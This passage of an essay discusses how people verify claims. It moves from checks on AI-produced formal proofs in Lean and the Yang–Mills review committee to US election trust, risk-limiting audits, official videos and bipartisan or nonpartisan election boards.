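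The more dangerous mistake makes a statement too easy to prove. Karazoupis (2026) deliberately built an example in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. The even Goldbach conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis replaced the exact equality with a subtraction that can't go below zero under Lean's rules for natural numbers. Lean therefore calculates 6 − 20 as 0, so the primes 3 and 3 pass as a solution for 20 and for every larger even number. All six kernels accepted the proof. Of 999,998 even numbers tested, the pair was a false solution for every one except the number 6. The kernels correctly checked a true statement, but it wasn't Goldbach's conjecture.

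An expert would spot either trick in a short statement, but some statements are very long. An AI-generated proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a vast theorem in algebra, relies on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. Guu (2026), in *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized*, warns of "semantic debt", which builds up when mathematicians reuse definitions that nobody has checked. Later updates can also change what a statement means while the code still compiles. Guu concludes that the community must still rely on the judgement of experts and code maintainers.

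Rerunning a large proof can also be difficult. Xena describes trying to compile Anthropic's 13 million lines of code proving Fermat's Last Theorem and quickly running out of memory. Anthropic then lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory for the check. The check therefore depended on the company's hardware, though not on trust in its mathematics. Most people will never run such a check and have to rely on someone who has. In a divided public, these checks would help only if each camp had experts it trusted who could run them.

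### The Yang–Mills committee

The review of OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists shows how experts can divide this work with a machine. The theory underlies physicists' account of the strong nuclear force, and the proof establishes that it is mathematically well defined. OpenAI gave the proof to five outside physicists and mathematicians, chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross. In early November 2026 they were checking whether the proof's Lean definitions matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether its formal and informal versions agreed.

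Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the computer could settle whether the formal proof was valid, but that the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". OpenAI's formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee therefore wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. An outsider who only reran the original proof would have correctly found it valid, without learning that its theorem was weaker than the one announced.

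The committee also complained that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction builds on. Lean can't check whether credit has been properly given, either.

The committee caused a dispute by withholding the proof from other researchers during the review. Lausson (2026), in *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI*, reported weeks of frustration among mathematicians before the release on GitHub around 10 November. Researchers who can't obtain a proof can't check it and have to take the experts' word. The committee replied that holding the proof briefly had been worthwhile, since the review had exposed real shortcomings, but it accepted that a group shouldn't set the policy it applies. On 25 November Douglas and colleagues released all the remaining OpenAI material they had, marked as unassessed, and promised not to delay further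 releases until physicists had discussed the matter openly.

### Why most political claims are different

A proof starts from definitions and axioms that both sides accept, but most political claims have none. Before Lean could check the claims in Musk's dispute with Grok over left-wing and right-wing violence, someone would have to define political violence, decide how to weigh a killing against a burned building, and decide when an attacker counts as left-wing or right-wing. Each choice could change the answer, and both sides can see in advance which choices would help them.

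They would also need a list of attacks. Lean could confirm that the totals follow from the list, but not that the list is complete or that a police report is accurate. Someone who rejected the list could accept the proof and still reject the verdict.

Some political disputes contain parts that opponents can check for themselves. Either party can check whether the figures in a budget add up, and rival campaigns can watch a recount of paper ballots. Researchers from opposing camps could also copy sport by settling their definitions before they see the data, and publish the data and code so that either side can repeat the analysis. This would make it harder to choose a definition to suit the result, but it would not reassure people who think someone falsified the data.

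## American vote counts and the audits that check them

Rival campaigns can send observers to a recount of paper ballots, but most voters have to rely on election officials for the result. Those officials act as verifiers, and in a close race nearly half the voters dislike the verdict. Elections therefore show how much people's trust in a verifier depends on getting the answer they wanted.

### Winners trust the count more

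*Contingent Confidence* (Clinton, 2025) measured the winner effect around the 2024 presidential election. It surveyed about 54,000 registered voters, including some 2,000 a day just before and after Election Day, and asked how likely it was that votes across the United States "were counted accurately". The share of Republicans who thought this very or extremely likely rose 31 percentage points as soon as the television networks projected that Donald Trump had won. Among Democrats, it fell 12 points. By mid-December the two parties were about equally confident, and almost 40% of each still had doubts.

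Officials had not suddenly changed how they counted votes. Voters' confidence in their own state's count moved in much the same way, even though states run their elections differently. Clinton also interviewed the same 6,000 voters in October and December. Of the Republicans, 37.5% were confident only after the election, while 17.5% of the Democrats were confident only before it. The voters whose feelings towards the two parties differed most were somewhat more likely to shift in this way.

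Clinton suspects motivated reasoning, since doubting the count may be less painful than accepting that one's views are unpopular. But a voter could also draw a reasonable inference from the result. Suppose a Republican thinks there is a 50% chance that Democrats will rig the count, and that Trump would win a rigged count 20% of the time and an honest one 50% of the time. If Trump wins, the voter's belief in rigging should fall to 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.25), or about 29%. If Trump loses, it should rise to 0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.25), or about 62%. In neither case has the voter learned anything about how officials handled the ballots. The most partisan voters may have moved furthest because they began with the strongest suspicions, so their larger shifts don't prove that they reasoned badly. (Their initial suspicions may still have had no good basis.)

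Winning doesn't always raise a party's trust in elections. Republicans won the House of Representatives in the 2022 midterms, yet the Center for Transparent and Trusted Elections' *Surveying Public Trust in American Elections* reports that confidence rose among Democrats and independents but not among Republicans. Republicans may not have felt like winners, since Democrats kept the Senate and did better than many forecasters expected.

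Having their party in power may also raise voters' confidence before an election. In April 2020, when Trump was president, 87% of Republicans and 43% of Democrats expressed confidence in the coming election, according to Pew Research Center (2026).

### Why two surveys of the 2026 midterms seem to disagree

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. Afterwards, 52% of Republicans told researchers at the University of California San Diego that they trusted the vote count, down from more than 80% after the 2024 election, according to NPR's *Trump initially accepted the midterm results* (2026). Thad Kousser, who co-directs the university's election centre, said a swing of about 10 points in either direction would be closer to ideal.

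The States United Democracy Center's *Survey*, from an advocacy group that supports state election officials, suggests a milder reaction. The group and the polling firm YouGov interviewed the same 1,222 Americans just before and after the midterms. The share of Democrats who were completely or fairly confident that American elections are "free, fair, and secure" rose from 56% to 73%. The share of Republicans with little or no confidence rose only from 34% to 39%.

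Much of the apparent conflict comes from the baselines. UC San Diego's 30-point drop compares Republicans after a defeat with Republicans after a victory two years earlier. *Trust in American Elections Has Declined Since 2024* (Kousser, Prather and colleagues, 2026) reports figures from between those dates, including a survey of 11,406 eligible voters that ended in January 2026.

| Confidence in the national vote count | Democrats | Republicans |
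|---|---|---|
| Just before the 2024 election | 89% | 54% |
| Just after it | 77% | 82% |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | 64% | 65% |

Republican confidence had therefore fallen 17 points by the start of the midterm year. It fell the other 13 points over a period that included both ten months of campaigning and the defeat. Some of that later drop probably also came before the vote. The Associated Press reported in *Democrats' faith in election results is falling but still exceeds Republicans'* (2026) that in October Democrats again had more faith in election results than Republicans, even though Democrats' faith was falling. States United began its interviews about a week before Election Day, so its comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of the result.

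The questions also differ. UC San Diego asked whether officials would count, or had counted, votes accurately. The phrase "free, fair, and secure" may also make people think about intimidation at polling places or who can vote. Many Democrats had feared that federal agents would interfere at the polls, which did not happen, so some might have felt reassured even if their party had lost. But independents in the States United panel could have felt the same relief, and their confidence hardly changed, which suggests that most of the Democrats' 17-point rise was a winner effect.

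The two Republican figures are also hard to compare because States United counted people who lack confidence, while UC San Diego counted people who have it. If the panel included about 400 Republicans, chance alone could produce a change of close to five points.

The measured level of trust in a single election depends on the survey's wording. Clinton's results imply that Republican confidence in 2024 rose from about 25% to 56%, while Kousser and colleagues recorded a rise from 54% to 82%. Clinton counted only people who thought an accurate count was very or extremely likely, whereas Kousser and colleagues also counted those who were "somewhat" confident. The increases were nearly the same, at 31 and 28 points. Changes in the answers to one question are therefore more informative than a headline figure for trust in elections.

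### People doubt other places' counts more than their own

After the 2026 midterms, 81% of people who had voted for Republican candidates, and nearly all who had voted for Democrats, were confident that officials had counted their own vote accurately (Van Green, *Broad Satisfaction With 2026 Midterm Election Administration*, 2026). Earlier that year, 70% of Republicans and 72% of Democrats expected their state or local government to run a fair and accurate election (Marist Poll, *Election Security, March 2026*). Many Republicans who distrust the national count therefore seem to think the problems are elsewhere in the country.

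Familiarity might explain some of this. Clinton surveyed about 1,400 local politicians and officials. Before the 2024 election, Republicans who ran elections were almost 30 points more confident in the national count than other Republican local leaders, and they were still 20 points more confident afterwards. Running elections may teach people about the safeguards, or people who already trust elections may be more willing to run them.

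### How a risk-limiting audit works

Most Americans vote on paper ballots that machines count. In a post-election audit, officials check some of the paper against the machines' results. Many states examine a fixed share, often between 1% and 5%, which can be far more than necessary after a landslide and too little after a close race.

In a *risk-limiting audit*, the sample size depends on the margin of victory. Officials first choose a *risk limit*, the largest chance they will accept of confirming a wrong winner. They then draw paper ballots at random until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough to meet that limit. If it never is, they count every ballot by hand.

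Suppose the machines report that candidate A beat candidate B by 55% to 45%, and officials set a risk limit of 5%. In one simple version of the audit:

1. The auditors start with a score of 1.
2. For every ballot they draw for A, they multiply the score by 1.1 (55 ÷ 50). For every ballot for B, they multiply it by 0.9 (45 ÷ 50).
3. They confirm A's victory once the score reaches 20 (1 ÷ 0.05).

If the first 600 ballots contain 330 for A and 270 for B, the score is 1.1³³⁰ × 0.9²⁷⁰, or about 20.2, and the auditors can stop. If the ballots instead split 315 to 285, the score is still about 1, and the auditors must draw more ballots.

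This limits the risk of accepting a wrong result. If the candidates actually tied, each ballot is equally likely to raise or lower the score by 10%, so the score stays at 1 on average. A score that can't go below zero and averages 1 has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever reaching 20. If B really won, the chance is even smaller. A wrong result will therefore usually lead to a full hand count, which corrects it.

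The number of ballots that auditors need depends heavily on the margin:

| Reported result | Average sample at a 5% risk limit, if the result is right |
|---|---|
| 60% to 40% | about 150 ballots |
| 55% to 45% | about 600 ballots |
| 51% to 49% | about 15,000 ballots |

The number of ballots an audit must check hardly depends on the size of the electorate, just as one spoonful is enough to taste a well-stirred pot of any size. An audit needs even fewer if it compares each sampled ballot with the machine's record of that ballot. Dalela, Kulyk and Schürmann (2021) report in *Voter Perceptions of Trust in Risk-Limiting Audits* that officials in Denver needed to check only 523 of 393,826 ballots in 2020, with a risk limit of 4%. They also calculated that as few as 166 of about 15.6 million ballots could have been enough for Kenya's 2017 presidential election, with a limit of 1%.

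A 5% risk limit means that if the announced winner actually lost, the audit has at most a 5% chance of missing the error. It does not mean that there is a 5% chance the announced winner lost. The guarantee depends on officials having kept the ballots secure. If someone had added or replaced ballots before the audit, the auditors would be checking the altered ballots.

Auditing a sample of ballots cannot answer every complaint about an election. In Kousser and colleagues' survey, 51% of Republicans distrusted the safeguards against voting by non-citizens, and 51% of Democrats distrusted the way states draw congressional districts. Even a perfect audit would address neither concern. The survey also found that 50% of Republicans doubted whether officials count mail ballots accurately. An audit would help with that doubt, but not with doubts about who filled the ballots in.

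### Which features of an audit raise confidence

Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues (2023), in *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?*, ran two main experiments in a survey of 2,000 Americans. In one, everyone read that a Democrat had won a recent presidential race. Telling some of them that audits had not changed the outcome had no detectable effect on their confidence. Others read that one state's audit had found a difference of 0.02% or 1% in the vote total, which made them slightly more confident that the right candidate had won, but not that the election was accurate and secure. Perhaps a specific figure made the audit seem more real, even though it revealed errors.

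In the other experiment, participants chose which of two counties had the more trustworthy result. The counties' audits varied in several ways, such as who had conducted them. Publishing the audit's results raised confidence most, and withholding them lowered it most. Participants also preferred audits of 10% of ballots to audits of 1%. Whether auditors found 0, 10 or 100 discrepancies made no consistent difference.

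Officials may therefore have little to fear from admitting a few mistakes. Most Republicans in the survey believed that officials miscount more than 5% of ballots on average. Only 13% of Republicans put the share below 1%, while most Democrats did. To someone who expects thousands of errors, 100 may sound reassuring. The researchers did not test much larger numbers in this experiment, partly to avoid giving participants a false impression of real elections.

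Hiring an outside contractor raised confidence on average, but the effect differed by party. Republicans and independents preferred contractors, while Democrats trusted them less than they trusted officials. Jaffe and colleagues attribute this to reviews of the 2020 results that Republican politicians had commissioned from outsiders in Arizona and Wisconsin. A change that pleases one camp and alienates the other is a poor way to settle a dispute between them, even if it raises average confidence.

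Every county in that experiment had held an audit, so the choices show which kind of audit people prefer but not how much an audit increases trust. Republicans also had more confidence in counties where a Republican had won, and Democrats had less confidence in them.

### The problem of small samples

Dalela and colleagues found that people were less reassured by risk-limiting audits after learning how few ballots the auditors would inspect. In March 2021 the researchers described an imaginary election with about three million voters to 105 US residents. At first, 70% thought that such an audit would or might strengthen their confidence in the result. That share fell to 44% after they were told the number of ballots to be inspected, which ranged from 51 to 2,372 depending on the margin. The share who gave a negative answer rose from 17% to 45%, and nearly all of those people thought the sample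 was too small.

Before seeing the figure, the median participant wanted auditors to check 6.9% of ballots. The largest sample the method required was 0.08%. About one in seven participants who gave a number wanted a full recount.

This result can fit with Jaffe and colleagues' finding about publication, though the two seem to conflict. Jaffe's participants never read about an audit of less than 1% of ballots, and they too preferred larger samples. Publishing an audit's findings can help even if disclosing how few ballots were examined does harm.

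Dalela's experiment is much weaker evidence, though. The participants were mostly young and well educated, and no comparison group answered the same question twice without seeing the number. Participants read that the auditors were "99% certain" of the outcome, which misstates a 1% risk limit. They got no explanation of how so few ballots could justify that certainty. A short account of why the number of ballots needed hardly depends on the size of the electorate might have changed their reactions.

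Verified Voting's *Bridging the knowledge gap* gives some reason to think that explaining audits increases support for them. The group, which promotes election audits, held eight focus groups and surveyed 800 likely voters in 2024. It reports that people across the political spectrum supported risk-limiting audits after learning about them, and that support rose notably among Republicans and independents. But people who support an audit may still not trust the count it confirms.

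Officials could instead audit more ballots than the mathematics requires. Dalela and colleagues suggest running a separate audit in each district. In the example above, if 50 counties each audited a 55–45 result, they would examine about 30,000 ballots in total rather than 600. This would add little certainty about the statewide winner, but it would help catch local mistakes.

The participants also said they would be more confident if the number of ballots to check came from an openly available scientific paper, independent experts or an agreement among all the competing parties. An agreement made before the election would resemble the rules that tennis players accept before a match, because no party could know whether it would later want to call the sample too small.

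### Showing voters how officials check the count

The way officials present an audit also affects how much it raises confidence. In The Elections Group's *Visual Audit Summaries Boost Election Confidence*, more than 6,000 Americans saw either a graphic about recycling or one that summarised a real audit in an example jurisdiction. All the audit graphics raised confidence in that jurisdiction's elections. The most effective one explained the process in simple steps, and the least effective concentrated on the results. Confidence rose more among independents than among members of either party.

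This resembles Wang and Ophir's finding that an explanation of how a fact-checker worked narrowed the partisan gap in its credibility. It also agrees with O'Neill's point that evidence is useful only to people who can understand it. "The machine and hand counts matched" means little to someone who doesn't know how auditors compared them.

Graphics do not always work, however. *How Research–Practice Partnerships Can Strengthen Experiments* (Boudreau, Gaudette and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of three posters about election security on about 1,500 people in the San Francisco Bay Area, none of which had a detectable effect. The posters listed general protections rather than the steps of an actual audit, which may explain the different result. The experiment was also too small to rule out a slight benefit.

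In *Election Transparency*, Case, Atkeson and colleagues (2026) let some Florida voters explore an online dashboard with audit results and ballot images from Leon County. Others saw an audit report from their own county, and a third group saw neither. From two samples totalling 2,439 voters, the researchers concluded that seeing an audit can raise confidence and that interactive formats show promise. Ballot images also bring vote counting a little closer to a computer-checked proof, because a sceptic can count the images without trusting the official total, though they must still trust that the images match the paper ballots.

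### Thirty-second videos from officials

*Can Official Messaging on Trust in Elections Break Through Partisan Polarization?* (Gaudette, Hill and colleagues, 2025) tested videos that election officials had produced. Soon after the 2022 midterms, 8,338 Americans watched either official videos or ordinary advertisements. Videos from Colorado, Georgia, Texas and Los Angeles County raised local viewers' trust in their own state's elections by an average of 0.12 points on a four-point scale. The effect ranged from 0.07 in Los Angeles County to 0.21 in Texas, where one video was a Fox News interview with the state's chief election official.

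The videos' average effect on trust equals about a fifth of the gap between Democrats and Republicans before the experiment. In a national test with videos from Virginia and from Maricopa County, Arizona, Republicans, Democrats and independents responded about equally, so the gap between the parties stayed about the same. The videos also raised trust among sceptics, which many people would not have expected so soon after an election.

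Like the audit graphics, the videos mainly affected trust in the places they described. Local videos hardly changed opinions of other states. When people across the country saw the Virginia or Maricopa video, their trust in other states' elections rose six times as much as their trust in their own state's.

This pattern makes it less likely that participants were simply trying to please the researchers, but it creates a practical problem. A Republican in Texas who suspects fraud in Arizona will learn little from a Texas official, and Arizona's officials have little reason to spend money on reaching viewers in Texas.

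Boudreau and colleagues studied what makes such videos work. They filmed Stephen Richer, then a senior election official in Maricopa County, repeating lines from one of his television interviews in the style of an advertisement. The interview and the advertisement each raised trust in the county's count by about 0.27 points, so officials with no advertising budget could use interviews instead.

The researchers also compared a federal agency's video with versions that three states had adapted. Viewers of a state's version trusted that state's count 0.16 points more. The difference might come from the state's reputation as a source or simply from hearing the state's name, because the adapted videos changed both.

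In another comparison, the simpler of two videos raised trust more. The one about how officials in a Californian county check each vote four times raised it by 0.17 points, while the one that went quickly through 48 security measures raised it by only 0.08.

All these experiments measured trust within minutes of a single message, and no politician attacked the official in between. The videos did not make people more likely to say they would vote.

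### Concessions and party leaders

When Gaudette and colleagues asked Americans whom they trusted to judge whether an election was fair, 50% chose state and local election officials and 17% chose their own party's leaders. But people hear about elections far more often from party leaders than from county officials, and voters may underestimate how much their leaders influence them.

Concessions should be especially persuasive to the loser's supporters. They can expect their candidate to complain if there is any chance of having been cheated, so they should think it very unlikely that the candidate would concede after really winning. In the belief formula, the loser is a friendly verifier giving an unwelcome verdict. The winner's assurance that the count was honest is not persuasive in this way.

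The 2020 and 2024 presidential elections fit this reasoning but don't prove it. Kamala Harris conceded promptly in 2024, and Democratic leaders defended the count. Democratic voters still lost some confidence, so a concession does not eliminate the winner effect. But twice as many Democrats were confident after losing in 2024 as Republicans after losing in 2020, according to Clinton. Trump had refused to concede in 2020, and 22% of Republicans trusted the national count in the weeks before his supporters attacked the Capitol. The two elections also differed in other ways, including the pandemic and the amount of voting by mail.

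Republican confidence rose immediately after Trump won in 2024. Clinton points out that voters usually adjust to their leaders' messages gradually, which suggests that the result itself mattered. But Republican claims of fraud also became quieter after the win, so Clinton treats the measured change as the combined effect of the result and what leaders said about it.

Experiments on how political leaders' messages affect trust in elections have given mixed results. Gaudette and colleagues cite one in which messages affirming the 2020 result made Republicans more trusting, and another in which messages from the Republicans Mitch McConnell and Arnold Schwarzenegger had no effect. In other research they cite, voters whose candidate lost became less trusting even when the candidate had not alleged fraud. Leaders may find it easier to deepen suspicion than to remove it, but these experiments don't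 settle that.

In 2026 Republicans heard their leaders both accept the election results and question them. On election night, Trump told Fox News that he would accept the results, and prominent losing candidates conceded. Days later he asked online whether anybody really believed the election had been "honest". Among Republicans, 52% trusted the count, but that figure does not show which message had more influence. Only 15% of Republicans thought politicians talked about voter fraud too much, so leaders also had an audience that wanted to hear about it.

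Yet the concessions mattered whether or not they changed voters' minds. By conceding, a losing candidate accepts the verdict in practice, and a transfer of power depends more on that than on what supporters tell pollsters.

### How much procedure can do against an unwelcome result

Researchers can't randomly choose the winner of a real election, so they can compare the effects of procedure and outcome only roughly. In Jaffe and colleagues' first experiment, among participants who read only that a Democrat had won, Democrats' confidence in the winner exceeded Republicans' by about 0.45 on the researchers' scale. The largest effect of any information about audits was 0.06, roughly a seventh of that gap. Some of the gap reflects Republicans' greater distrust of elections in general, so the gap overstates the effect of the outcome. Still, the outcome also had a larger effect than procedure in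 Tyler's experiments.

The videos were more effective, but their results use a different scale from Clinton's. If an average rise of 0.12 points meant that 12 viewers in 100 moved up one step and nobody moved down, at most about 12 in 100 would have crossed from distrust to trust, compared with the 31 in 100 Republicans who became confident after Trump's victory. The Maricopa videos' rise of 0.27 could in theory reflect a shift almost as large as the Republicans'. But those videos changed opinions of only one county, and the researchers asked viewers about it almost immediately.

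Procedure moves both parties' trust in the same direction, while an election result moves it in opposite directions. If every state had run a campaign that worked as well as the average video, and the gains had lasted and carried over to the national count, Republican trust after the 2026 midterms might have been as high as 64% instead of 52%. That would be a worthwhile gain, but trust would still be 18 points below its level after Republicans won.

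## Bipartisan and nonpartisan oversight boards

Videos and audits can show voters how officials count ballots, but they don't change who is in charge. Party politicians run elections in most of the United States, so a losing candidate's supporters can often blame an opponent for the result. Reformers have proposed two kinds of board to deal with this suspicion. A *bipartisan board* divides its seats between rival parties, so each can watch and block the other. A *nonpartisan board* has members with no party role, such as retired judges.

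### What each design offers a suspicious voter

Suppose a Democrat wins an election, and a Republican voter thinks there is a 50% chance that the count was rigged. The voter assumes that Democratic officials would certify the win either way, so their approval proves nothing. Republican members of a bipartisan board might certify 60% of honest defeats but only 10% of rigged ones. A neutral body would certify every honest count and no rigged one, but the voter may suspect that a supposedly neutral body secretly favours Democrats and would certify anything. With these invented figures, the belief formula gives:

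| Who certifies the Democrat's win | Chance of certifying an honest count | Chance of certifying a rigged count | Voter's belief that the count was honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic officials | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Bipartisan board | 60% | 10% | 86% |
| Nonpartisan body that the voter thinks is 50% likely to be neutral | 100% | 50% | 67% |
| Nonpartisan body that the voter thinks is 90% likely to be neutral | 100% | 10% | 91% |

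The bipartisan board is persuasive for the same reason as the bridging rule: some of its members had a motive to object. But the board would fail to certify four in ten honest counts, and each failure would lower the voter's belief that the count was honest from 50% to about 31%. The nonpartisan body avoids this problem, but it persuades only voters who believe it is neutral, and politicians can attack that belief.

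### Wisconsin's board of judges

Wisconsin has tried both designs. In 2007 its legislature created the Government Accountability Board with near-unanimous support, according to the advocacy group Common Cause Wisconsin. Prosecutors had recently charged legislative leaders from both parties over using state-paid staff in political campaigns. The board had six former judges, and Wisconsin's judges run for office without party labels. A panel of appeals judges proposed candidates, and the governor chose among them. The law professor Daniel Tokaji considered the board unique among American state election authorities, according to an Election Law Blog summary of his work.

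In its eight years the board rarely deadlocked, as Wisconsin Watch (2020) reported in an investigation with ProPublica. But it angered Republicans by helping to investigate Governor Scott Walker's campaign in the 2012 recall election. The political scientist Kenneth Mayer told The Badger Herald, a student newspaper, that Republican lawmakers had come to believe the board leaned Democratic. They passed a law in 2015 to abolish it.

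Having no party ties therefore did not protect the judges from accusations of bias after they investigated one side's leader. It may also have left them with no party to defend them. Tokaji warned that an evenly split replacement would behave like the Federal Election Commission, which oversees campaign finance and often deadlocks. In remarks reprinted on Election Law Blog, he said only "a glutton for gridlock" would copy the commission.

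### The commission that replaced it

| | Government Accountability Board (2008–2016) | Wisconsin Elections Commission (since 2016) |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Six former judges | Three Republicans and three Democrats |
| Who chooses them | The governor, from candidates proposed by appeals judges | Legislative leaders choose four; the governor chooses two former clerks from the leaders' lists |
| Tied votes | Rare | Five in about four years, then at least 19 between January and October 2020 |
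| Main critics | Republicans | Republicans after the 2020 election; Democrats also challenged its guidance in 2026 |

One tie came three days after the April 2020 primary. The Supreme Court had ruled that late-arriving ballots counted only if they had a postmark from Election Day or earlier, but many had no legible postmark. The three Democrats wanted to accept all ballots that arrived by the day after the election, and the three Republicans wanted to reject any without a legible postmark. The commission tied twice and left the decision to local clerks. The village of Cambridge counted its unpostmarked ballots, while the city of Janesville did not. One clerk rejected a pastor's ballot, although his wife's, mailed at the same time, counted.

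Wisconsin Watch found that commissioners from both parties consulted party leaders before important votes. The Republican Robert Spindell said it was his job to "protect the interests of the Republican Party". The Democrat Ann Jacobs defended party labels because they let the public see where members stand. She has a point, since voters can allow for a bias they know about.

The design alone doesn't explain the gridlock, because the same commission tied only five times before 2020. In 2020 it faced a pandemic, a surge in postal voting and a presidential race in a closely divided state. Most of the ties also came after Spindell joined in late 2019. The members still agreed on some contentious matters. They voted unanimously to send absentee ballot applications to 2.6 million voters, and two Republicans joined the Democrats to keep the rapper Kanye West off the ballot, although many people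 thought his candidacy would help Trump.

Members sometimes also produce a tie for tactical reasons. In June 2023 the three Republicans voted to reappoint the commission's administrator, Meagan Wolfe, and the three Democrats abstained, according to WKOW's *What comes next for WEC administrator after reappointment vote deadlock?* (2023). The Democrats cited a court ruling that they thought allowed her to stay after her term ended. A reappointment would have gone to the Republican-controlled Senate, which had already refused to confirm her predecessor. Counting ties therefore overstates how often the two sides disagreed about the question before them.

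In Wisconsin, the election commission's chair certifies results, so a tied vote cannot block them. *Wisconsin August primary election results to be certified Tuesday* (Amouzou, 2026) reports this procedure for the August 2026 primary. It prevents deadlock but gives up the main advantage of a bipartisan board, because a member of one party gives the final approval. Jacobs was chair when Joe Biden narrowly won the state in 2020, so a suspicious Republican learned little from the certification.

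### Attacks on the commission and what polls show

Republicans designed the Wisconsin Elections Commission, but many turned against it after Trump lost the state by just under 21,000 votes. Republican lawmakers and candidates for governor called for abolishing it, as did Michael Gableman, who led a Republican-commissioned investigation of the election. Trump endorsed the idea, UpNorthNews reported, while the Democratic governor and the Republican speaker of the state Assembly opposed it. In July 2026, Democrats challenged the commission's guidance that voters could not recast an absentee ballot if their candidate dropped out (Goldhaber, 2026, *Democrats challenge Wisconsin Elections Commission guidance on absentee ballots*).

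Equal representation did not reassure many Republican voters either. Wisconsin Public Radio cites a Marquette University poll in which 60% of the state's Republicans had little or no confidence in the 2020 result. But the poll measured confidence in the result, not in the commission, so it can't show whether Republicans would have trusted a board of judges more. Trump's defeat and his claims of fraud could have produced a similar figure under either design.

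Democrats won full control of Wisconsin's government in November 2026, for the first time in 17 years, and can rewrite its election laws from January. *How Wisconsin Democrats want to transform election law after flipping the legislature* (Shur, 2026) reports that their stated priorities are more money for elections and letting clerks start processing ballots the day before an election. A later majority can change or abolish any board that a legislature creates by ordinary law. If Democrats brought back the board of judges, Republicans could see it as a takeover, even though the original board began with support from both parties.

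### How Wayne County's board stalled

Michigan's county boards of canvassers, which certify local results, each have two Republicans and two Democrats. On 17 November 2020 the board in Wayne County, which includes Detroit, split 2–2 over certifying the presidential election. Biden had won the county by more than 300,000 votes. The Republicans objected that ballot counts did not match the number of recorded voters in many Detroit precincts, but the mismatches involved only a few hundred votes.

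After hours of angry public comments, both Republicans changed their votes that evening, and the board certified the result unanimously. Trump called them that night. The next day they signed statements saying they wanted to withdraw their approval, but state officials said the law gave them no way to do so.

The unanimous vote should have been persuasive evidence for Trump's supporters, because two Republicans had endorsed his defeat. But the Republicans' reversals made it easy to argue that they had given in to pressure. If voters think members would approve a rigged count to escape an angry crowd, the members' approval is much weaker evidence. Democrats could likewise blame the attempted withdrawal on Trump's call. A bipartisan verdict helps only if both camps believe the members were free to refuse.

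Michigan voters amended the state constitution in 2022 to require canvassers to certify results based on the official vote totals. This makes another stalemate less likely, but it also makes certification less informative, because a Republican canvasser who has to sign gives a suspicious Republican voter no more reassurance than a Democratic one would.

### A review controlled by one side

Republicans in Arizona's Senate went further in 2021 and commissioned their own check of the 2020 result. They hired Cyber Ninjas, a Florida company whose chief executive had promoted claims of election fraud, to recount about 2.1 million ballots from Maricopa County by hand. Groups that supported Trump's claims paid most of the cost. The recount gave Biden 99 more votes than the official count and Trump 261 fewer.

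Trump's allies had chosen the company, so its verdict against him should have been unusually convincing to his supporters. But its report also listed thousands of ballots as potentially suspect. County officials disputed these claims, while Trump said the review had uncovered fraud. His supporters could therefore cite the review without accepting its count.

The Arizona review may also have damaged trust among people who had accepted the result. *Post-Election Audits and Voter Confidence in Election Results* (Gerenday, 2022), an undergraduate thesis at Emory University, used existing survey data and a survey experiment and found that audits, particularly partisan ones, could lower confidence, especially among Democrats and people whose candidate had won. Gerenday concluded that the review had led some voters to see audits as a way for losers to overturn elections.

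That explanation is plausible but hard to separate from other causes, since Trump and his allies were attacking the 2020 result in many other ways. It fits Jaffe and colleagues' finding that Democrats trusted outside contractors less than election officials. An audit run by one party can thus lower the other party's trust without persuading the first party's supporters to accept defeat.

### Whether partisan officials tilt results

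The case for new boards often assumes that partisan officials help their own side, and most have the opportunity. *Nonpartisan Election Officials*, part of the Democracy Reform Primer Series, reports that in 84% of the nearly 2,900 American counties that run elections, voters choose the election official in a partisan race or a partisan official appoints one. Daniel Thompson, the political scientist who wrote the primer, tested whether partisan officials help their own side in a study with Joshua Ferrer and Igor Geyn.

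They compared counties where a Democrat had narrowly won the race for election official with counties where a Republican had. Comparing all counties by the official's party would have been misleading, because Democratic officials tend to serve in Democratic places. Counties with close races should be alike on average in other respects, so a consistent difference in later presidential results would suggest that officials were tilting the results.

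The researchers found no such difference. Their estimates suggest that Democratic presidential candidates did at most 0.3 percentage points better where a Democrat ran the election, and possibly worse. The study covered more than 3,000 officials in 1,313 counties across 21 states, Ferrer wrote in The Conversation. Turnout, waiting times and the share of provisional ballots rejected were also similar under officials of either party. Officials did not seem to help their party even in competitive states, where a small advantage would matter most.

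Thompson also describes a study of polling places in North Carolina, where the governor's party controls every county election board. When the boards moved polling places, they affected about 16% of their own party's voters and 15% of their opponents'.

This evidence makes large, routine manipulation unlikely, but it can't rule out small or occasional manipulation. Thompson's study could reliably detect an average advantage only if it were about 1.5 points or more. Biden won Wisconsin in 2020 by about 0.6 points, so an advantage too small for the study to detect reliably could decide such a race if officials across the state favoured the same candidate. The study also looked at local officials, not the state officials who oversee them.

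The public may still suspect local officials of bias. In an MIT survey that Ferrer cites, 75% of both Democrats and Republicans wanted a nonpartisan process for selecting election officials. If officials already behave neutrally, such a process would do little to make results fairer, but it might increase trust. Thompson treats this as an open question, since partisan officials might be especially good at convincing their own party's voters that an election was fair, and a nonpartisan system would lose that advantage.

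### Officials as messengers

Other surveys support Gaudette and colleagues' finding that people trust election officials more than party leaders, even though many of those officials belong to parties. A report published by MIT Election Lab describes a survey of 2,002 voters shortly before the 2022 midterms. Voters were more likely to agree that election results could be trusted when their state's chief election official said so than when a Republican or Democratic leader did. Republicans trusted every messenger less, including leaders of their own party.

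In May 2026, 65% of Americans had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the local officials who run elections, and 67% trusted those who certify results, according to States United's *Americans Trust State and Local Officials the Most in Running Elections*. Partisan selection evidently does not prevent most people from trusting local officials. Perhaps many don't know how their officials were chosen, or care more that they are local. Courts must often resolve a board's deadlocks, and 57% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans trusted them to judge allegations of fraud fairly.

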